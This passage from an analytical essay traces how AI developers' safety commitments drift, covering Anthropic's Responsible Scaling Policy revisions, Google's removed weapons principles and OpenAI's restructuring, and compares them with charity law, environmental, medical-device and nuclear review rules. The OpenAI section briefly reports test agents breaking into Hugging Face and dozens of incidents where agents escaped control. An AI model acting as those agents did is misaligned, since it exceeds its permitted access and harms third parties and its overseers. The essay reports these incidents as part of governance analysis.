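Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two situations. Both arise when it has built a model that could replace its entire research staff and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards, it must delay until its own are as good. But if one careless competitor is close behind, neither rule applies, and Anthropic may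 go ahead as long as it explains its reasoning in a risk report. The board and the trust must approve the report if the comparison with competitors played a major part.

People would most want a rule in that situation, and Anthropic rewrote the policy to handle it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to pause or invoke the footnote.

### The case for the change

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that the thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The second reason was that the political climate had turned toward competition and growth. The third was that some of the safeguards at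 higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had judged that protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* in February 2026 that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". He denied that the company had made a U-turn.

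Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a more personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", but wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always said it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. That last claim is true of the later versions but less true of version 1.0, where the exception covered only an extreme emergency.

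The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could have forced a very expensive upgrade or a pause. This is the best argument for the change. A tripwire is a condition fixed in advance that obliges a named body to stop and act. If the people who would have to stop also decide whether the condition has been met, they have a stronger motive to find that it hasn't when stopping is more expensive. This incentive is an equally good argument for giving the decision to someone else.

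### The criticism

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued the risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

Their objections are still substantial. They argue that a real pause would have been a credible sign of serious danger and might have pushed others to act, whereas a report in which a company admits unacceptable risk and justifies going ahead will not get the same reaction. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and might now weaken theirs without adding anything in return. Anthropic would still be setting its own goals and grading its own progress. And if the problem was that no company could act alone, Anthropic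 should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, told *TIME* that moving away from fixed thresholds might allow a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows slowly without ever setting off an alarm. If a company asks in each report whether a model is acceptable given what competitors are doing, it can answer yes every time while the risk they all accept keeps rising.

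Other critics cared more about trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, though he credited it with saying so in advance. Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, had reason to think the promise was firm. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, argued there in *RSPs are pauses done right* that policies like Anthropic's were a better route to a pause than calling for one directly. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding and failed to correct them.

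### Drift or one open reversal?

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause mostly in a single step, version 3.0, which it announced, explained at length and opened to criticism. That fits one open reversal much better than drift in the strict sense. It also fits sensible adaptation, if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would have made the world less safe. Nobody can check that, because Anthropic never reached the point of having to pause.

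The change in version 3.0 was smaller than it looked because Anthropic had already weakened the promise in a footnote in October 2024. Someone comparing version 3.0 only with version 2.2 could fairly say, as Karnofsky did, that the commitment had always been conditional. Compared with version 1.0, the change is much larger. In the early versions, Anthropic also promised to pause until it met requirements that it had deliberately left largely undefined for Level 4 and above.

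Amodei's November 2026 essay shows how far Anthropic's commitments have moved since 2023, when the company needed adequate safeguards in order to continue. He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and added that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". By his account, a lack of adequate safeguards would no longer be enough to make Anthropic stop.

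### Redefining the research threshold

The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often than any other part of the policy, and drift is a better description of those changes. The threshold matters because AI that improves AI could make every other danger arrive sooner.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced a threshold for AI research and development, and version 2.1 split it in two. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case", a document that identified the risks of the model pursuing aims of its own and explained how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version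 3.0 removed the lower threshold and the requirement to write an affirmative case for models that crossed it.

The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day. So it was doing much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, without conceding that the model had crossed it.

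Version 3.0 kept the higher threshold, which Anthropic would reach if AI compressed two years of progress into one. Version 3.1 made clear that this meant progress in AI itself, not the productivity of researchers. Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold again by requiring a pace at least double both the expected rate and the fastest earlier one. For example, suppose AI capabilities have never improved by more than 10 points a year without AI's help, and would now improve by only 5 without it because progress is getting harder. If AI tools keep the pace at 10, they have doubled the expected rate, but reaching the threshold would take at least 20. Anthropic explained that it wanted to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't indicate. The reason is sound, but both revisions made the threshold harder to reach.

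The July revision took effect a week before the date that Anthropic's August risk report covered. In that report Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR read the unredacted version and concluded in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

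Zinner compared three versions of a paragraph in Anthropic's filings to sell shares. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had already missed one in this way. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the policy's threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The policy allowed this because it refers to a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect".

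This is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic kept moving its threshold to avoid reaching it. But Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, and outsiders can't check the forecasts. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

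In a move that resembled a pause, Anthropic next postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It will also wait 14 days after training a record-setting model before using it for research on future ones. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Amodei called the measures voluntary.

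Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 was thus closer to the 2023 promise than the policy then in force required. How much this shows about its priorities depends on how the delay affected it financially. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that Anthropic had raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public eleven days earlier. More than 1,000 people have signed a statement about its risk-taking that came out the day before the sale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the share price rose on news of the delay. A delay that investors welcome can't show what Anthropic would do if they objected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the company sometimes does the right thing when it hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't.

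### Refusing the Pentagon

In the same week as version 3.0, Anthropic refused to change another of its rules. It had moved into government work gradually. In 2024 it added exceptions to its usage policy to let agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, and it partnered with the defence contractor Palantir. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon then asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

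Amodei rejected the Pentagon's final demand on 26 February 2026, two days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

This is the clearest case of Anthropic accepting a large loss to keep a written limit, and it is strong evidence against the idea that commercial pressure weakens every commitment. It also bears on the argument that drift comes from staff and suppliers with a stake in profits, since hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the refusal.

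Anthropic's refusal of the government's public ultimatum is weaker evidence against gradual change. Volokh's small-change tolerance concerns proposals that seem too minor to fight, and this ultimatum was not minor. Anthropic had already accepted several smaller steps into defence work. Its two exclusions also rest on different grounds. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but he objected to fully autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough, and he offered to help with research to improve reliability. The exclusion of autonomous weapons could therefore end as models improve, without anyone at Anthropic changing their mind.

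### Google's list of excluded uses

Google had written its own limits in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In *AI at Google: our principles* (2018), Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, listed four kinds of AI application that Google would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people
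- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

He added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training and veterans' health care.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a version that had no such list. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior executives, explained the update in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work* (2025). They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on technology that supports national security. They replaced the exclusions with promises of human oversight and respect for international law, but did not mention that the list had been removed. Reporters noticed the removal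 by comparing the old page with the new one.

Google changed the text once, on a single day, but its conduct is harder to interpret. In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government under a $1.2 billion contract, despite protests from some employees. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google as one of four suppliers for a cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. Google could defend both contracts under its 2018 principles because the principal purpose of a cloud service isn't to injure anyone, so its military business grew for years without any change to the principles.

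In July 2025, after the deletion, Google won one of the Pentagon's AI contracts, worth up to $200 million. That December, the Pentagon made Google's Gemini the first model on a new AI service for its roughly three million staff. The old list would probably have allowed a general office assistant too, so neither deal shows that the deletion changed what Google was willing to do. But since the deletion in February 2025, employees objecting to a weapons project can no longer cite the written rule they won in 2018.

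Google's case is closer to drift than Anthropic's decision on pausing, because Google never explained why limits on weapons and surveillance that were right in 2018 had become wrong by 2025. Competition with other countries may be a good reason to work with the military, but it doesn't obviously require a company to drop a rule against surveillance that violates international norms.

### Wording and conduct

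Comparing texts takes little effort, and anyone can check the result. It works best when a company keeps old versions online, dates them and marks the changes, as Anthropic does. But it only tracks what a company promises, which can differ from what it does. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but kept its existing safeguards, then held back models that the new wording would probably have let it release. Google's list stayed the same while its military contracts grew.

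Checking conduct directly is much harder, as a study of 16 AI companies shows. From 2023 onward, the companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including on outside testing and protecting their models from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping them. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, the same year it removed its profit cap, so a company can score well on one set of promises while moving away from another.

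Companies scored lowest on the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. The scores measure what companies disclose, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would score zero, just like one that left them unprotected.

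## How courts, officials and regulators have judged accumulated change

Wang and colleagues could score AI companies only on what the companies chose to disclose. Courts and attorneys general can demand an organization's private records, and some can block or reverse a change. But they usually get involved because of a proposed sale or a lawsuit, so they tend to examine one change in a longer history.

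### How a charity may lawfully change its purpose

A charity's directors may change its activities as long as it still serves its stated purpose. To change the purpose itself, at least for money the charity already holds, they need a court's permission, and the state attorney general takes part in the case. Courts apply a rule called cy pres, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, explains that the original purpose must have become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. The assets must then go to a purpose reasonably close to the original one.

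In the classic American case, the Boston abolitionist Francis Jackson left money in his will for the campaign against slavery and for people who had escaped it. Slavery ended before the courts had settled his estate. In 1867 the highest court in Massachusetts redirected the first fund to educating freed slaves and the second to poor Black people in Boston.

Courts can be strict about letting a charity depart from a donor's instructions. Beryl Buck left oil shares to help the needy and support other good causes in Marin County, a rich area north of San Francisco. The shares later became worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, asked to spend some of it in poorer nearby counties. A California court refused in 1986 because the foundation could still do what Buck had asked, even if the money might have done more good elsewhere.

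Cy pres would have made it hard for the tutoring charity's board to openly give up teaching children whose families couldn't pay. But the board never asked to change the charity's purpose. It changed fees, customers and staffing, which the law mostly leaves to directors.

The dispute over OpenAI's plan of December 2024 was also about whether a charity was changing its purpose or only its activities. Chan Loui understood the company's position to be that only the nonprofit's activities would change, since it could still benefit humanity by giving away its share of the profits. She found this plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but argued that OpenAI's purpose depended on controlling how the company developed AI. The company might also have argued that this purpose was impracticable because investors would not fund AGI while a nonprofit was in charge. Critics replied that the mission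 didn't require OpenAI to build AGI first. No court ruled on either argument, because OpenAI withdrew the plan.

### CareFirst: a refusal that lasted

In November 2001 CareFirst, the nonprofit Blue Cross company for Maryland, Delaware and Washington, DC, agreed to become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint, which had grown out of California's Blue Cross plan. The price eventually reached $1.37 billion, and the money would have gone to public causes in those three jurisdictions.

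Steven Larsen, Maryland's insurance commissioner, rejected the sale of CareFirst on 5 March 2003. State law let him approve it only if it was in the public interest, and he found that it wasn't. The bidding had not produced a fair price. Executives stood to gain large payments that conflicted with the state's rules against private benefit from charitable assets. Directors had accepted, without properly testing it, management's argument that CareFirst needed a buyer's capital, and had not given the nonprofit mission serious weight when they decided to sell.

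Larsen had to decide on one sale, but his last finding also addressed whether the board still understood the company's purpose.

His refusal left the same board in charge, so that spring the legislature wrote a mission for CareFirst into state law, including affordable and accessible insurance, and provided for new directors. The national Blue Cross association argued that the state had taken control of CareFirst and moved to withdraw CareFirst's right to the Blue Cross name. A settlement in federal court in June gave the state less say over the board and let CareFirst, which is still a nonprofit, keep the name.

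The refusal depended on a law that let one official say no, more than a year of investigation, and a legislature willing to change the board afterward. It was also possible because CareFirst was profitable and could carry on without a buyer. A commissioner's refusal could not have saved the West Virginia plan that collapsed in 1990. Regulators therefore have the most freedom to stop a conversion while the organization is healthy, before its managers can show that they have no alternative.

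### Musk v. Altman: too late to sue

In his lawsuit, Elon Musk invited a court to examine OpenAI's whole history. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves and broken a charitable trust, an obligation to use his gifts only for the nonprofit's purpose. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure.

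On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had assisted the alleged breach. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form.

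Both sides claimed more than the jurors had found. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, told reporters the jurors had judged Musk's account to be "stories, not facts". Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it", according to American Bazaar. As the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* explains, the jurors didn't rule on whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission.

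Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, and he filed on 5 August 2024. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, a deal he said had removed the profit caps. OpenAI pointed to earlier events, including the end of his direct donations in 2017 and the creation of the for-profit company in 2019. Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to dismiss the case over timing because the date was a disputed fact. The jurors found that Musk knew about the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

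A time limit on lawsuits works badly for gradual change if it starts at an early step. If a three-year limit had started in March 2019, when OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, it would have run out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared and more than two years before OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A donor who sued in 2020 would have had a weak case, because the nonprofit was still in charge and the cap was in place. By December 2024 her case would have been much stronger, but it would have been too late to sue.

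Restarting the time limit at each step solves only part of the problem. A donor to the tutoring charity who sued in 2021 would be in time to challenge the 2020 sale, but too late to challenge the 2008 fees or the 2017 cut in free places. If the court then compared the charity only with its state just before the sale, the time limit would have led to a per-step review.

There are still good reasons for time limits. Witnesses forget and reinterpret what they remember, so a trial in 2026 about conversations in 2017 depends heavily on whichever notes and emails have survived. Staff and investors also make plans based on a decision that nobody has challenged. OpenAI had taken billions from Microsoft by the time Musk sued, and a court that unwound the 2019 structure would have disrupted the plans of thousands of people who had relied on it. Limits also encourage people to object early, when a step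 is easiest to reverse, instead of saving up a claim until it will do the most damage. Savitt accused Musk of delaying his claim in this way to attack a competitor.

Musk is also a poor example of someone deceived by small steps. He had taken part in the 2017 talks about a for-profit company, so he knew more in 2019 than almost any other donor. The case shows how a limit works, but the limit is harder on people who learn of each step only from an announcement.

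One compromise is to give public officials more time to sue than private plaintiffs. California's attorney general has ten years after a breach to sue to enforce a charitable trust. An attorney general has less reason than a business rival to wait for a convenient moment, but may have political reasons to wait.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. A successful appeal would probably lead to a new trial, since no jury has considered the rest of his claims.

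### What California and Delaware required of OpenAI

The attorneys general of California and Delaware examined OpenAI's recapitalization before Musk's trial. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise her, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She was the legal representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity.

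Neither she nor Rob Bonta of California formally approved the deal. They agreed not to object, in return for commitments set out in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The most important commitments concern the OpenAI Foundation's powers over the company.

The Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors comes from special Class N stock, not from its 26% stake. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell the whole stake and still control the board. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create other shares that vote on directors.

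On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board effectively has the right to approve the company's actions on safety, and it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell how far these powers reach.

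Other conditions let the officials keep monitoring the company. It must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new company mission, or weaker Class N rights. Bonta can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

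However, notice does not give Bonta a veto. If the Foundation's board decided to give up its Class N stock, he would have three weeks to persuade it not to or to go to court. The protection is therefore weaker against changes that the Foundation's own directors want than against changes they oppose.

The officials also chose a recent baseline. They required the company to adopt the mission "as currently codified" in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so the agreement protects the mission as it stood after several earlier changes. The 2015 certificate said OpenAI would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit when applicable. The version Chan Loui quoted in 2025 says it will seek to "distribute" the technology. Selling access to a closed model fits the later wording much more easily.

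Some critics wanted the charity fully separated from the company. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, had asked the attorneys general to move the charity's assets to an independent organization, as happened when Blue Cross of California converted, according to LAist. That would have ended the conflict between the charity and the investors, but also the charity's control over how OpenAI develops AI, which Chan Loui considered the charity's main purpose.

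### The record after a year

Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that opposed the original plan, checked each commitment in September. The table combines its findings with later events.

| What OpenAI agreed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | Kept on paper; no public conflict has tested it |
| The safety committee can halt or delay releases | Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally asked for two delays and met no resistance |
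| Directors consider only the mission on safety | The rule is in the company's charter; critics doubt that directors follow it |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board within a year | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | No public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
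| The company publishes an annual report on its mission | None by early September, when the first was nearly due |

Not For Private Gain could only presume that OpenAI was complying with at least six of the conditions, because the relevant contracts and meetings are private. The committee's two delays are the best evidence that the arrangement works, although nobody has said publicly which models it delayed or why.

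In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests didn't need to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI learned that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Not For Private Gain asks whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier warnings.

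Another group of critics judged in the *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreement, that OpenAI had met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The critics called Christiano's appointment last-minute and suspected it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The appointment came seven weeks early, so it wasn't quite last-minute, but the attack may well have influenced the timing. The critics also list directors' personal interests in companies that do business with OpenAI, including the chip maker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement.

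Their charge that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is only partly right. Gioino reported that the word disappeared from the summary in OpenAI's tax filing. But the certificate of incorporation, which is the text a court would enforce, includes efforts to "safely develop and distribute" the technology in the legal purpose quoted by Chan Loui. The attorneys general required OpenAI to keep that purpose.

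OpenAI emphasizes the size of the charity. In a letter to Bonta's office in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would gain the technology and money to spread AI's benefits. The nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made it the largest American charity, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, though it had held the stake for only two months and couldn't spend shares like cash. At Musk's trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The OpenAI Foundation's homepage lists three priority programmes, and overseeing the company isn't one of them.

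California's attorney general has given two very different assessments of OpenAI. In October 2025, Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* that his office had won concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized". In November 2026 he sued the company and the Foundation. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

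No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar intrusions, which supports his first point but doesn't explain why OpenAI's monitoring missed this one.

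Bonta sued under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, not under the 2025 agreement. His reasons aren't public, but the agreement mostly governs who appoints directors, who sits on committees and who must receive notice. OpenAI can meet nearly all of those terms while running its tests badly. The laws Bonta chose allow a judge to order changes to the tests.

His office also had influence over OpenAI in 2025 that it would not have over most AI developers. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promising to benefit humanity. Only OpenAI made its promise as a charity, so only OpenAI needed an attorney general's consent to restructure. But any developer could face a suit like the one Bonta filed in November.

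### Three rules on comparing a change with the past

Larsen, Jennings and Bonta had to decide for themselves how far back to look, but regulators of land, medical devices and nuclear plants follow rules that settle this in different ways.

| | Who reviews | Compared with what | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental reviews, 1978 rule | The federal agency that decides on a project | The effects of all past, present and foreseeable projects together | Whenever a project needs a federal decision |
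| US medical devices, the 510(k) route | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A similar device already on the market | Once before sale, and again after major changes |
| Nuclear plants in Europe and many other countries | The operator, then the national regulator | The plant's original safety case and current standards | Every ten years |

### Environmental reviews: adding the projects up

Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before they build, fund or permit them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, told agencies to include each project's "cumulative impact", meaning its effect added to those of all other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever took them. The Council explained that such an impact could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". The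 loss of New England's marshes in hundreds of small tracts fits that description.

The choice of baseline could weaken the rule. In 2005 the Council advised agencies that they could usually rely on the present state of the environment, which already reflects past damage, without reviewing the history of each earlier project. Suppose a bay once had 1,000 acres of marsh, developers have filled 400, and a new project would fill 2 more. The project would destroy a third of one percent of the remaining marsh, but it would bring total losses to 40.2% of the original marsh. An official who sees only the first figure could approve a similar project every year.

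Courts sometimes enforced the rule by sending projects back when an agency had ignored cumulative effects. But the underlying law only requires agencies to study damage, so an agency could predict severe cumulative harm and approve the project anyway. Many of the shorter reviews also neglected cumulative effects (Burris and Canter, 1997, *Cumulative impacts are not properly addressed in environmental assessments*). Full environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average in the 2010s, and developers complained that the duty to consider everything gave opponents endless grounds to sue.

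The Council repealed the definition in 2020, during President Trump's first term, and restored it in 2022 under President Biden. In February 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order on which the Council based its power to make binding rules, it withdrew all of its regulations on these reviews, effective in April. In May the Supreme Court held that the agency reviewing an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah didn't have to study the effects of separate projects, such as new drilling at one end of the line and refining at the other.

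Agencies may still consider cumulative effects, and the law still covers the reasonably foreseeable effects of the project itself. But the general duty to consider the combined effects of separate projects existed only in a regulation, which one administration could repeal without Congress. The regulation had lasted more than forty years because successive administrations chose to keep it.

### Medical devices: a chain of resemblances

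Since 1976, companies have been able to sell many new medical devices in the United States by showing the FDA that they are "substantially equivalent" to devices already legally on the market. People call this the 510(k) route, after a section of the law. The earlier device may have reached the market the same way. Makers usually don't need to test the new device in patients.

This route compares each new device only with an earlier one, so small differences can accumulate along the chain. If each new hip joint sheds 5% more metal than the one before it, the tenth new joint sheds 63% more than the original, though no maker ever compared the two.

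The ASR XL, a hip implant with a metal ball in a metal socket, is a real example of the danger. The FDA cleared it in 2005. Metal parts that rub together can release particles that damage the tissue around the joint. DePuy, the Johnson & Johnson company that made the implant, recalled it in August 2010, after records from England and Wales showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's claimed resemblances to earlier devices through a chain of 95, spanning more than five decades. Some of those earlier devices had also done badly in patients.

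Metal-on-metal hips belonged to the highest risk class, which was meant to require evidence of safety and effectiveness. But the FDA let device types that predated 1976 keep using the shorter route until it wrote a rule for that type. It wrote the one for metal-on-metal hips in 2016, eleven years after clearing the ASR XL.

In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) route could not establish safety by comparing devices with older ones, since the FDA had never properly assessed many of those older devices. The committee advised replacing the system, but the FDA kept it. Companies defend the route because it is quick and cheap, and most devices that use it cause no known trouble. A wheelchair that differs slightly from last year's doesn't need a clinical trial. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) later found that devices were about six times as likely to have a recall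 of the most serious kind if the devices they were based on had also had one. Some types of device are riskier than others, which may explain part of that gap, but the finding fits the idea that faults pass from older devices to the newer ones based on them.

In 2018 the FDA proposed to encourage comparisons with newer devices, noting that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on devices more than ten years old. This would help new devices keep up with better technology, but it would do nothing about accumulated differences. Comparing a device with a more recent predecessor makes each step smaller without showing how much the devices have changed in total.

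### Nuclear plants: everything at once, every ten years

Over thirty years, the operator of a nuclear plant replaces pumps, alters control rooms and may raise the reactor's power. Each change has its own safety check. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends a periodic safety review about every ten years to cover the combined effect of all modifications, along with ageing and new technical knowledge. European Union law requires a review at least every ten years.

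The operator examines fourteen subjects, including the plant's design, the actual condition of its equipment, its management and its procedures. It then assesses how the findings interact, because weaknesses that are tolerable separately may be dangerous together. The operator compares the plant with current standards as well as its original safety case, so a plant can fail without having changed. The national regulator checks the work and can demand repairs or refuse to let the plant keep running.

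In France, the review has led to expensive changes. In 2011, after a ten-yearly review of the country's oldest operating reactor, at Fessenheim, the regulator let it keep running only if the operator thickened the concrete slab beneath it by mid-2013. The operator did so.

Japan also introduced ten-yearly reviews in the 1990s, but they did not prevent the disaster at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, when a tsunami much higher than the plant's defences cut off power to its cooling systems. The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident found that nobody, including the reviewers, had reassessed the plant's vulnerability to external hazards "in a systematic and comprehensive manner" during its lifetime.

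The United States never adopted the ten-year review. Its regulator argues that constant inspection, regular updates to each plant's safety report, and a full review of ageing at licence renewal achieve as much. Operators may make many changes without permission as long as the added risk is no more than minimal. Guidance accepted by the regulator applies this to the radiation dose an accident could cause by letting each change use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin between the estimated dose and the limit. If the estimated dose is 10 and the limit is 25, the first change may add 1.5, the second 1.35 and the third about 1.2. Ten such changes could raise the estimate to nearly 20, using up about two thirds of the original margin, but no number of them could push it past 25. The rule still depends on someone setting the limit at the start and calculating the dose honestly each time.

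## Tripwires and review points for AI developers

Suppose an AI developer revises its safety framework seven times, and each revision keeps 90% of the commitments in the previous version. Comparing the last two versions would show only a 10% loss, but fewer than half of the original commitments would remain (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). To keep 80% of them through seven revisions, the developer would have to keep about 97% each time. The document's length doesn't reveal the loss, because developers also add commitments.

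### Adding up small steps

Factories face a similar problem when a machine goes wrong too slowly for any one product to look faulty. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a test, now called the cumulative sum, that adds up small errors until they amount to something. An organization could use the same formula:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

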